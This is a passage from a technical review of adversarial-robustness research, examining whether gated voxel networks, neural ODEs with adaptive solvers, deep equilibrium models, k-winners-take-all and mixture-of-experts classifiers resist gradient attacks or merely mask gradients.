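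The attacks also differ in how they compute the loss. The ordinary attack computes it on voxels, while the gate-aware attack first converts the network's scores from voxels back to points, again weighted by membership. Both attacks used the same step size and λ. If the team chose those settings for the gate-aware attack, they may not have been the best for the ordinary attack.

Tao and colleagues do not report how much each change contributes. Their released code for indoor scans has a separate λ for the input, the convolutions and the output. A tester could therefore repeat the control suggested for SkipNet by keeping the soft conversions at the input and output and holding only the convolutions' gates constant.

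### Street scans and single objects

The third set of scans, SemanticKITTI, comes from a LiDAR scanner on a car. Tao and colleagues used 30-step attacks on Cylinder3D, another sparse convolutional network. At a budget of 1 cm, the ordinary gradient lowered the mean IoU from 66.91% to 29.77%, and the gate-aware gradient lowered it to 29.13%.

Their explanation is that this network receives each point's coordinates as input features, as well as using them to choose a voxel. Part of that information survives the conversion to voxels, so backpropagation can carry gradients from the loss directly to the coordinates. The ordinary gradient then shows how the network responds to a point's position, and the gate term adds only the effect of voxels appearing or disappearing.

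The quality of the baseline attack evidently matters too. The 2021 paper reported scores of 36.93% under the ordinary attack and 31.16% under the gate-aware one at the same budget. In the final version, the score was 7.2 percentage points lower under the ordinary attack but only 2.0 points lower under the gate-aware one, so the gap shrank from 5.8 points to 0.6. The network used coordinates the same way both times, so that cannot explain the change. Corrections to the code may have contributed.

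Cylinder3D's voxels are also large, measuring 10 cm outwards from the scanner and 19 cm in height, with an angle as their third dimension. With a budget of 1 cm, only about 28% of evenly spread points can cross a voxel boundary in at least one of the first two directions. An attack can therefore change fewer voxel assignments, and leaving those changes out of the gradient matters less.

The ModelNet40 experiments help to separate these explanations, because in them the network also receives coordinates as features. The task is to classify a single object, such as a chair, from 2,048 points on its surface. Tao and colleagues scaled each object to fit a sphere of radius 1 and used voxels 0.05 wide. They combined each gradient with BIM and with two attacks derived from C&W, PointPert and KNNPert. KNNPert also penalises points that stray from their neighbours. The table gives accuracy under these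 attacks; without an attack it is 92.38%.

| ε | Random | BIM, ordinary | BIM, gate-aware | PointPert, ordinary | PointPert, gate-aware | KNNPert, ordinary | KNNPert, gate-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85.73 | 83.10 | 82.46 | 84.40 | 82.65 | 82.62 | 82.05 |
| 0.05 | 79.09 | 64.06 | 55.15 | 72.57 | 55.92 | 59.32 | 48.50 |
| 0.1 | 41.73 | 25.85 | 19.12 | 35.90 | 21.47 | 19.81 | 8.95 |
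| 0.2 | 6.48 | 3.81 | 3.12 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 4.90 | 2.96 |

At budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, the gate-aware gradient lowers accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points more than the gradient without the gate term, so the gate term still helps when the features include coordinates. Its benefit does not depend only on how many points can cross a voxel wall. At a budget of 0.02, about 99% of evenly spread points can leave their voxels, but the difference in accuracy is below two percentage points for all three attacks.

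The choice of attack matters about as much as the gate term. At a budget of 0.1, adding the gate term to PointPert lowers accuracy from 35.90% to 21.47%, while switching to KNNPert and keeping the ordinary gradient lowers it to 19.81%. The perturbations in this test are clearly visible at every budget, unlike those of 1 cm or less on the indoor scans.

### The shape of the soft gate, its slope and its cost

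Tao and colleagues compared their sigmoid with two existing ways to measure membership. Bilinear interpolation multiplies the three values $1 - d_i$, so membership declines in a straight line along each axis. The radial basis function is $\exp(-\|d\|^2)$ for points inside the voxel and 1/26 of that for points outside. The 2021 results on ScanNet, again as mean IoU in per cent, were:

| ε | Ordinary gradient | Bilinear | Radial basis | Sigmoid |
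|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 60.44 | 68.08 | 36.14 | 25.79 |
| 1 cm | 55.51 | 60.21 | 16.62 | 11.51 |
| 2 cm | 38.65 | 32.62 | 8.29 | 5.76 |
| 5 cm | 8.70 | 11.73 | 5.00 | 3.83 |

With bilinear interpolation, the attack is weaker than the ordinary one at three of the four budgets, so a soft gate can be worse than none. Tao and colleagues attribute the ranking to how closely each function approximates the hard gate, and a small calculation supports this. A point halfway between the centre and the wall along every axis is well inside its voxel, but bilinear interpolation gives it a membership of only 0.42, compared with 0.83 for the radial basis function and 0.98 for the sigmoid with λ = 20.

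The radial basis function does surprisingly well, given that its value drops abruptly by a factor of 26 at the wall. Its derivative does not include that jump, but it does point towards the wall, and the direction may be enough for an attack that sets the length of each step separately.

The image experiments left open whether the gain comes from information about gates or from smoothing the network. The results for λ make smoothing alone an unlikely explanation. On ScanNet at 0.5 cm, the smoothest gate tested (λ = 5) gave the weakest attack. Every value from 20 to 40 left a score between 24% and 26%, even though the network with λ = 40 is the closest of these to the real one.

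At larger budgets the best gate is less steep. With a 1 cm budget, the score was 10.87% at λ = 10 but 20.8% at λ = 40. A larger budget lets the attack use more distant gates, and the earlier rule for the best slope gives these a smaller λ. By that rule, λ = 25 suits points about 1.2 mm from a wall and λ = 10 suits points about 3 mm away. Including the gates matters more than the exact choice of λ. For budgets up to 2 cm, even the worst λ tested beat the ordinary gradient by at least 14 percentage points.

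The extra voxels increase the computation each attack needs. At 0.5 cm, the gate-aware attack on ScanNet took 344 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 206 billion for the ordinary one. At 5 cm, it took 1,076 billion, about four times the ordinary attack's 273 billion, because it ran convolutions at 475,000 voxels instead of 119,000. Including all 26 neighbours of every occupied voxel would take far more computation. An ordinary attack with four times as many steps would be a fairer comparison at the largest budget.

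### Other attacks on voxel networks

Object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in LiDAR scans, provide independent evidence that voxels can hinder gradient attacks. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) attacked eight detectors on two driving datasets. When they shifted points along the gradient, detectors that use voxels seemed more robust than those that process the points directly.

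Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how most voxel detectors compute their input. The detectors average the coordinates of the points in each voxel, so every point in a voxel receives the same gradient and the attack moves them all in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also note that a moved point may end up in a different voxel. A soft gate would treat the points individually, because each point's membership depends on its own distance from the voxel's walls.

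They found that perturbations computed on networks for a different task damaged the voxel detectors significantly more than perturbations computed on the detectors themselves, which is a classic warning sign of gradient masking. This result does not show how much of the masking comes from the missing gate term, because the shared gradients weaken the direct attack too.

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) tries to strengthen attacks by weighting the gradients, adapting the step size and dividing the cloud into random parts. A survey, *Deep learning for 3D point cloud processing* (2025), describes an attack that perturbs only 3.5% of the voxels but causes substantial errors in detectors on three driving datasets.

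*Less Is More* (2025) chooses small groups of points for their joint effect and reports success on every attacked input after changing only a few points. It selects them using second derivatives, which describe how moving one point changes the effect of moving another. Emptying a voxel is an extreme case, because the gate stays open until the last point is removed.

Attackers can also switch voxel gates without using a soft gate. *APC* (2026), which proposes a defence, divides point-cloud attacks into those that add, drop and shift points. Adding a point to an empty voxel opens its gate, and dropping the only point in a voxel closes it. An attacker could try such changes one at a time, measure how each affects the loss, and keep those that raise it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test on Tao and colleagues' networks or independently repeated their point-cloud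 experiments.

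## Neural differential equations: when a solver chooses its own steps

Neural differential equations adapt only through the number and length of their solver's steps, because they have no layers to skip. In 2020, researchers found that some of these networks, trained without adversarial examples, classified more than 60% of images correctly under PGD. Other attacks then reduced the accuracy of closely related networks to about 15% or less, so most of that robustness was false. It is less certain that the changing steps caused this false robustness. The main measurements date from 2020 to 2023.

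### How the solver picks a step

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) treats a residual block's correction f as a speed and lets the feature y move continuously:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(y, t)$$

The starting value y(0) comes from the image, and the output is the value of y at a fixed end time, such as t = 1. A solver approximates the path of y in steps of length h. The simplest solver, Euler's method, computes y + h · f(y, t), which is a residual block when h = 1. RK4 evaluates f four times per step to follow the path more closely. Both methods use the step length the user sets.

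An adaptive solver chooses the length itself. DOPRI5, the most common one in this research, computes two results for each trial step, $y_1$ and $\hat{y}_1$, one more accurate than the other. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, give the error estimate as

$$\text{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{y_{1i} - \hat{y}_{1i}}{\text{tol} + \text{tol} \cdot \max(|y_{0i}|, |y_{1i}|)} \right)^2}$$

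where $y_0$ is the feature before the step, n is the number of values in it and tol is the tolerance, which the user sets. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back and tries again. In both cases the next step length is

$$h_{new} = h \cdot \min\big( 10, \; \max( \text{safety} \cdot \text{err}^{-1/5}, \; 0.2 ) \big)$$

where safety is a constant such as 0.9. An error of 32 makes the solver retry with 0.45 times the length, and an error of 1/32 makes the next step 1.8 times as long. The input enters through $y_0$, $y_1$ and $\hat{y}_1$, which all depend on the image, so a perturbation can change every step length.

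### What a fixed step leaves out of the gradient

Write Ψ(y, h) for the result of one accepted step. Since h depends on y, the full derivative is

$$\frac{dy_1}{dy_0} = \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial y_0} + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{dh}{dy_0}$$

The second term corresponds to the gate term in a gated network, but unlike the gate term, it is not zero almost everywhere, because the step length varies smoothly until the solver accepts or rejects a different trial. Software can therefore include it in the gradient. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) compares a "naive" method, which differentiates through the whole search for a step length, with one that treats the accepted length as a constant. Both produce the same output but different gradients. Differentiating through the search can make the gradient vanish or explode, because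 the chain of trial steps is long.

The solver also makes a hard choice at err = 1, where it switches between one long step and a shorter one, and this can make the output jump. Both steps approximate the same curve, so the jump should be roughly as small as the tolerance, at least before later layers enlarge it. The jump from skipping a layer has no such limit. The smooth term should also be small at a tight tolerance, because an exact solver would reach the same end point wherever it placed its steps. If PGD fails because the steps change, tightening the tolerance should make it work again.

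### The same network with different solvers

Huang and colleagues designed a stabilized block to make a network robust. The block moves two features together and uses the same weights for both, but with the sign reversed and the matrix transposed for one of them. They prove that a small enough change to the block's input stays small however long the equation runs. The proof does not show that a perturbation within an attack's budget is small enough to leave the label unchanged.

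They used ordinary training for two networks, one made entirely of such blocks (SONet) and a ResNet with one such block in place of its first layer (SOBlock). For comparison, they trained a ten-layer ResNet with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the wider version of each network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | C&W | SPSA |
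|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

When tested with PGD, SOBlock seems better than the adversarially trained network on both clean and attacked images. But C&W, which also follows gradients, fools it on every image. SPSA, which does not use gradients, reduces its accuracy to 11.68% in 20 iterations, while PGD leaves it at 55.43% after 1,000. Against the TRADES network, the two attacks rank in their usual order, and SPSA is much weaker than PGD. The narrower SONet and SOBlock also fall to 0% under C&W, and do even worse under SPSA, at 2.50% and 7.64%.

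To find the cause, Huang and colleagues put the block into a larger network, a 34-layer Wide ResNet, and trained it with five solvers. They did the same for an ordinary neural ODE with three of those solvers.

| Network | Solver | Tolerance | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | fixed step | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | RK4 | fixed step | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
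| SOBlock | DOPRI5 | 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5 | 0.01 | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5 | 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3 | 0.1 | 92.85 | 66.00 | 52.84 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3 | 0.01 | 92.30 | 67.06 | 59.74 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3 | 0.001 | 92.38 | 65.03 | 55.31 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 92.42 | 61.16 | 55.84 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun | 0.01 | 92.43 | 63.95 | 53.79 |
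| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 92.73 | 57.68 | 45.33 |
| Neural ODE | Euler | fixed step | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | RK4 | fixed step | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | DOPRI5 | 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| Neural ODE | DOPRI5 | 0.01 | 87.46 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| Neural ODE | DOPRI5 | 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

Every network with an adaptive solver keeps some accuracy under PGD, while accuracy drops to 0% for every network with a fixed-step solver. Accuracy on clean images barely depends on the solver. Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive steps mask the gradient, and that a larger tolerance masks it more because the steps then shift more during an attack.

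### Why the changing steps may not be the whole cause

Fixed and adaptive solvers differ sharply, but tolerance has a smaller effect than this explanation predicts. Making DOPRI5's tolerance a hundred times stricter lowers SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD by only seven points, to 63.87%. With Bosh3, accuracy is highest at the middle tolerance. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loose tolerance also harms training in the less accurate solvers. That could hide the trend in those solvers, but it would not explain why so much apparent robustness remains at a tolerance of 0.001.

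Huang and colleagues also list where the solver placed its steps in the ordinary neural ODE during an attack. At tolerance 0.1, it took two steps throughout, and the point between them moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations of PGD. The number of steps changed only at tolerance 0.001, from three to four. PGD was least effective at 0.1, where the listed number of steps stayed the same.

The fixed-step solvers also took fewer steps, crossing the interval in a single step of length 1, while DOPRI5 took between two and four. A fixed-step solver with three or four steps would have been a closer match.

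The fault may also lie in how the software computes the gradient. A common technique, the adjoint method, solves a second differential equation backwards from the output, and its result can differ from the exact gradient. *Accelerating ODE-Based Neural Networks on Low-Cost FPGAs* (2020) shows that, for a single Euler step, the exact gradient uses the slope of f at the start of the step, while the adjoint method uses the slope at the end. Huang and colleagues do not state which method they used. If they used the adjoint method for every solver, this error should have hindered PGD on the Euler networks too.

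An adaptive solver on the backward pass would add further error. When a network is confident in the correct label, the gradient of PGD's usual loss can be tiny, say 0.0001 per value. The error formula adds tol to its denominator, so even at a tolerance of 0.001 the solver would accept an error as large as the gradient. C&W uses differences between class scores, whose gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. This would explain why C&W succeeded through the same adaptive solver on which PGD failed, but it is a conjecture. A tester could check it by multiplying PGD's loss by a million, which leaves the sign of the exact gradient unchanged but forces the backward solver to keep its error smaller relative to the gradient. Croce and Hein made PGD effective again on a static classifier with a similarly simple change of scale.

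### One set of weights, several tolerances

Huang and colleagues trained separate weights for each solver, so the networks that PGD broke differed from those that resisted it in weights as well as solver. A cleaner test would take the weights trained with DOPRI5, use them with RK4 and several short steps to compute the perturbations, and then apply those perturbations to the DOPRI5 network. Both solvers would follow the same curve, so the RK4 version should be a very good surrogate. If accuracy fell to nearly 0%, the adaptive solver would be the cause of the DOPRI5 network's resistance to PGD.

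Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*. They trained one network per dataset with DOPRI5 at a tolerance of 0.001, then attacked it with C&W at five solver tolerances from 0.0001 to 1 without changing the weights. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image at every tolerance, but the average perturbation was about six times larger at the loosest tolerance than at the strictest.

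On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 99.7% at the strictest tolerance to 69.7% at the loosest. C&W has no fixed budget, and a large enough change can turn any digit into another, so harmful inputs always exist and the attack must have failed to find them. Because the weights stayed the same, this is better evidence that a loose adaptive solver can hinder a gradient attack than the comparison between separately trained networks. It does not show whether the forward or the backward pass is responsible.

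Carrara and colleagues also computed perturbations at one tolerance and tested them at another. On CIFAR-10, 66.2% of the perturbations computed at a tolerance of 0.001 failed at 1, and 58.7% of those computed at 1 failed at 0.001. They propose a defence that classifies each image at 20 random tolerances and rejects it if the classifications differ. With one choice of threshold, this defence kept 92% of natural CIFAR-10 images and missed 15% of the adversarial ones.

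However, C&W's minimal perturbations only just change the label, so a slight change in the network can undo them. A somewhat larger perturbation might well work at every tolerance. The detection figures are also for an attacker who does not know about the defence. One who did could optimise over the random tolerances, as Athalye and colleagues did over random resizing.

### Claims of natural robustness

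In the same year as Huang and colleagues, Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion from similar measurements. Their neural ODE, also solved with DOPRI5, classified 69.94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 59.15% under 40-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. An ordinary ResNet dropped to 0%. They argue that small steps limit how far an adversarial change can grow, by a factor of at most

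$$c = e^{TK}$$

where T is the length of time the equation runs and K limits how quickly f changes with the feature. This bound explains little. The inequality behind it holds for steps of any length, including the ResNet's step of 1. Their CIFAR-10 network also ran for T = 500, so even if K were only 0.1, the bound would allow a perturbation to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

Chu and colleagues' own results contain signs of masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM stayed between 60.65% and 60.70% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 20/255. On MNIST, the network kept 75.23% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit. They also ran the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted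 label, and acknowledge that their network seems to fail against it on CIFAR-10. The attack had almost no effect on MNIST, but they allowed it only 1,000 queries.

Adaptive steps cannot explain every report of robust neural ODEs. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that earlier work that found them more robust than convolutional networks used Euler's method with ten fixed steps. It also found that robust accuracy on MNIST varied between versions of a four-stage Runge-Kutta solver. Later papers did not always add the stronger attacks. Purohit notes in *Ortho-ODE* (2023) that neural ODEs do poorly against gradient-free attacks, but tests a new variant only with FGSM, PGD and random noise.

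Adding a neural ODE to an already robust network has not helped much either. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) presents SODEF, a defence that steers an image's features towards stable points of the equation, where small disturbances should die away. With features from a TRADES network, the paper reports 57.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% for the TRADES network alone.

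That test included perturbations transferred from the TRADES network. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the transferred images were clean. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* instead transferred the perturbations that raised the TRADES network's loss the most, even if that network still classified the image correctly. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the TRADES network's 53.9% under AutoAttack.

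### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer f repeatedly until the feature stops changing, so that

$$z^* = f(z^*; x)$$

A solver looks for this fixed point z* and may need more iterations for some inputs than for others. If the solver converges, z* depends only on the equation, not on the number of iterations, and an attacker can compute the exact gradient by implicit differentiation at z*. If the solver stops too early, the implicit differentiation formula applies to a point that the network never reached.

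Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found this fault in an adversarially trained model whose solver took at most eight iterations. After every iteration, applying the layer again still changed the feature by more than 75% of its size. Ten-step PGD with the supposedly exact gradient left 79.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the 78.24% on clean images. They then ran the layer a few more times from the solver's last state and backpropagated through those steps, which reduced accuracy to 37.07%. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%.

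A second problem remained when the solver converged. The gradient depends only on the final state, so it works poorly for attacking a model that answers from an earlier state. Yang and colleagues trained a model with up to 50 iterations and read its answer from an early state. It kept 75.25% accuracy under PGD with the final state's gradient, but only 12.44% when they estimated the gradient at intermediate states. Input-dependent stopping cannot have caused this masking, because the model answered after the same number of iterations for every image.

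Under these corrected attacks, the best deep equilibrium models were about as robust as ordinary networks of similar size. The smaller model, which averaged its intermediate states, had 47.12% accuracy under PGD and 48.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.58% and 48.51% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The larger model had 51.70% and 54.09%, compared with 56.60% and 52.19% for a Wide ResNet.

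## Networks that keep only the strongest neurons or experts

A top-k network keeps only its strongest neurons or experts, so a perturbation can switch a unit off by raising a rival's value, without changing the unit's own. Researchers have tested two such designs. The first, a defence intended to make gradients useless, kept 50.7% accuracy under its inventors' attacks but only 0.16% under a better one. The evidence is less clear for the second, the mixture of experts. In one mixture tested in 2025, the router kept PGD from finding a weakness on about half of the test images, but no study has isolated the choice of expert as the cause.

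### A defence made of jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed replacing every ReLU in a network with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set k to a fixed share γ of the layer's values, usually 10% or 20%. In a convolutional layer, they treat the values from all channels and positions as one list.

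Unlike a ReLU, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) produces jumps. A neuron switches when it ties with another for kth place, and both neurons then have the same value v, which is usually not zero. If neuron i drops out and neuron j takes its place, the signal to the next layer changes abruptly by

$$v \, (W_j - W_i)$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights that connect the two neurons to the next layer. A smaller γ makes v larger. If a layer's values follow a bell curve, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean for γ = 0.2 and 1.28 for γ = 0.1. The jump can also change the winners in the next layer, and so on through the network.

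Xiao and colleagues prove that these switches lie close together. Their theorem concerns a single layer with random weights, and compares the winners for an input x of m values with the winners for a second input x′. Let β be the smallest squared distance between the two inputs that the theorem covers, measured at right angles to x and relative to the squared length of x. The winners differ with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ if the width of the layer is at least of the order of

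$$\frac{m}{\gamma \beta} \log \frac{m}{\gamma \beta}$$

In a wider layer, a smaller perturbation is therefore enough to change which neurons stay active. The theorem does not cover trained weights or measure how far the output moves. It also implies that a smaller γ makes the switches further apart and each jump larger. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose as γ fell to about 0.1, then dropped sharply.

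These networks can still learn, even though training also follows gradients. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer, two training images that point in different directions will probably share no winning neurons, so training can adjust the weights for one image with little effect on the other. The winners overlap more in real networks, but each weight update changes them for only a few images. Because the training loss is summed over all images, the resulting jumps almost disappear in the total. An attacker works on one image at a time, so the jumps are not averaged out.

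The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as percentage accuracy, with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.031. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

| Training | Activation | No attack | PGD | Transfer attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 46.3 | 71.0 | 43.6 |
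| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9 | 51.4 | 73.4 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7 | 49.8 | 70.6 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6 | 55.0 | 72.3 | 55.0 |

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the lowest accuracy after adversarial training rose from 42.7% with ReLU to 56.9% with k-WTA.

Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had broken earlier defences with BPDA. They argued that k-WTA was different because they knew of no smooth approximation to it, and an attacker would have to approximate every layer, accumulating errors. They also pointed out that transfer attacks did worse than PGD against k-WTA, whereas transfer attacks often do better than PGD when a defence masks gradients.

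### Estimating the slope over a wider area

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, including k-WTA. It plotted the k-WTA network's margin along a random direction, for perturbations of up to 0.1% of the input. The margin stayed roughly constant between repeated jumps to new levels. The gradient gives the slope of one plateau but not the height of the next.

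The original tests used 20 to 40 steps of PGD without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They suspected that the jumps might make the network worse than an ordinary ReLU network, by creating misclassified inputs in regions that the ReLU network classifies correctly with high confidence.

Their successful attack estimated the slope over the whole region within the budget. At each of 100 steps, it evaluated the network on 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, for a total of two million evaluations per image. The copies came in pairs, x + δ and x − δ, and the shifts δ had a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

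The paper describes this estimate in two ways that are not equivalent. The text refers to finite differences, and an estimate of that kind has the form

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} u_j \big[ L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j) \big]$$

where M is the number of evaluations, σ the standard deviation and $u_j$ a random direction. But the printed formula averages the ordinary gradients at the shifted points.

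The difference matters because an average of ordinary gradients leaves out the jumps. In the earlier one-dimensional example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives the average margin a slope of about +1.4 at the starting point, which leads the attack left to the misclassified inputs. The average gradient there is still −1. The printed formula also divides by σ, which is needed for a finite-difference estimate but not for an average of gradients, so the description in the text is probably correct.

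k-WTA therefore made adversarial training worse. The ReLU network with the same training had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other defences. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples, and if the defence blocks that attack, the network never learns to resist a stronger one.

They also explain why the transfer test was misleading. Two networks with the same design can differ considerably internally if their training started from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack cannot refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the transfer test weak and notes that it left out attackers who have all the training data and can query the network.

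*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested directly whether k-WTA removes adversarial examples or hides them. It restricted the perturbation to between one and six dimensions, few enough for a grid search, and compared that search with random sampling and with PGD using up to 20 restarts. On the k-WTA network, the grid search found vulnerable images that PGD missed, so the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

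Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a smooth approximation of k-WTA would also work. One candidate is to apply a sigmoid to each neuron's value minus the threshold for being among the top k, which would give a gate-aware gradient. Xiao and colleagues' objection that errors accumulate would apply, but the approximation could still work. Tao and colleagues later smoothed all 53 skippable layers of SkipNet at once, and their single-step attack became stronger.

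### What survives of the router's signal

A mixture of experts differs from k-WTA in one helpful way for an attacker, because part of the gate usually has an ordinary derivative. The router turns each expert's score $z_i$ into a weight $s_i$ with a softmax before it chooses the top k. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, write the standard layer as

$$s = \text{softmax}(z / \tau), \qquad y = x + \sum_{i \in T} s_i E_i(x)$$

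where T is the set of chosen experts, $E_i$ is an expert's output and τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the highest score. The derivative of a chosen expert's contribution is

$$\frac{\partial (s_i E_i)}{\partial x} = s_i \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x} + E_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation supplies both parts without a soft gate. The second part depends even on the scores of experts that did not run, because the weights of all the experts add up to 1. But the gradient contains no information about what those experts would have produced. An attacker can use it to weaken a chosen expert, but not to tell whether the replacement would be better or worse.

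In a layer that runs one expert, an attack may cause a switch by accident. If the chosen expert favours the correct class, the attack tends to lower that expert's weight, which brings the layer closer to choosing a different one. The gradient doesn't push the weight down in designs that apply the softmax only to the chosen expert, because the weight is then always 1 and its derivative is zero.

A soft mixture avoids the problem by running every expert. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, propose a defence that always combines nine ResNet-18 experts. They argue that it does not mask gradients because their attacks differentiate through the gate and all the experts, which does rule out a missing gate term. They also argue this from the steady fall in accuracy as the attack grows stronger, but that is weak evidence. SONet, one of the neural differential equations discussed earlier,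 also lost accuracy with more PGD steps even though its gradients were masked.

### Sensitivity at a routing boundary

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, derived a limit on how quickly the output of a soft mixture can change. Let $p_i$ be the weight of expert i, $f_i$ its output, $L_i$ the highest rate at which that output can change, and $r_i$ the vector that the router multiplies with the input to get the expert's score. Then

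$$\| \nabla f(x) \| \leq \sum_i p_i(x) L_i + \Big\| \sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x) \big( r_i - \bar{r}(x) \big) \Big\|$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the router's vectors, weighted by $p_i$. The first term comes from the experts and the second from the router. With two experts, the second term becomes

$$p_1 (1 - p_1) \, | f_1 - f_2 | \, \| r_1 - r_2 \|$$

The part of the mixture's gradient that comes from the router is close to zero when the router strongly prefers one expert. At the boundary, where both weights are ½, it equals a quarter of the difference between the experts' outputs times the difference between the router's vectors. The mixture is therefore very sensitive at the boundary if the two experts disagree there.

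This term has the same form as the derivative of the sigmoid gate, with the distance between the router's vectors in place of the slope λ. Multiplying those vectors by ever larger constants brings the soft mixture closer to a hard choice and increases the sensitivity at the boundary without limit. With a hard choice, the sensitivity has no finite bound unless the experts agree at the boundary.

The first term can favour the mixture. Puigcerver and colleagues compare linear experts under fixed routing with a single linear model. If the data fall into E groups at right angles to one another, each with its own expert, the experts can be less sensitive than the single model by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 for 32 experts. For other data the experts can be more sensitive. Because the comparison fixes the routing, it doesn't cover the jumps that occur when the routing changes.

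They then attacked V-MoE, a vision transformer in which every second feed-forward layer has 32 experts and runs two of them for each token. V-MoE misclassified 17.8% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 19.3% for the corresponding dense transformer, but needed about 39% more computation. It also made fewer errors over a wide range of perturbation sizes under 40-step PGD and 100-step AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. This advantage remained when both networks were adversarially trained.

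These attacks often changed which experts were chosen. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the change as 1 minus the overlap between the experts chosen before and after the attack. In the first layer they examined, it reached nearly 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD. Replacing one of a token's two experts leaves one shared expert out of three, a change of 0.67. A value of 0.5 could therefore mean that three quarters of the tokens had one expert replaced. Since V-MoE kept its advantage, the team suggests that experts give similar outputs near a boundary. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the versions with more than two experts were about equally robust, which fits this idea.

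If that explanation is right, the jumps are small and the ordinary gradient is adequate. But PGD and AutoPGD follow the ordinary gradient, so they might also miss harmful switches. As with SkipNet, a more direct check would be to rerun the attacked images with the experts chosen for the clean images. A gradient-free attack would show whether V-MoE's advantage over the dense transformer is real.

### How easily the choice changes

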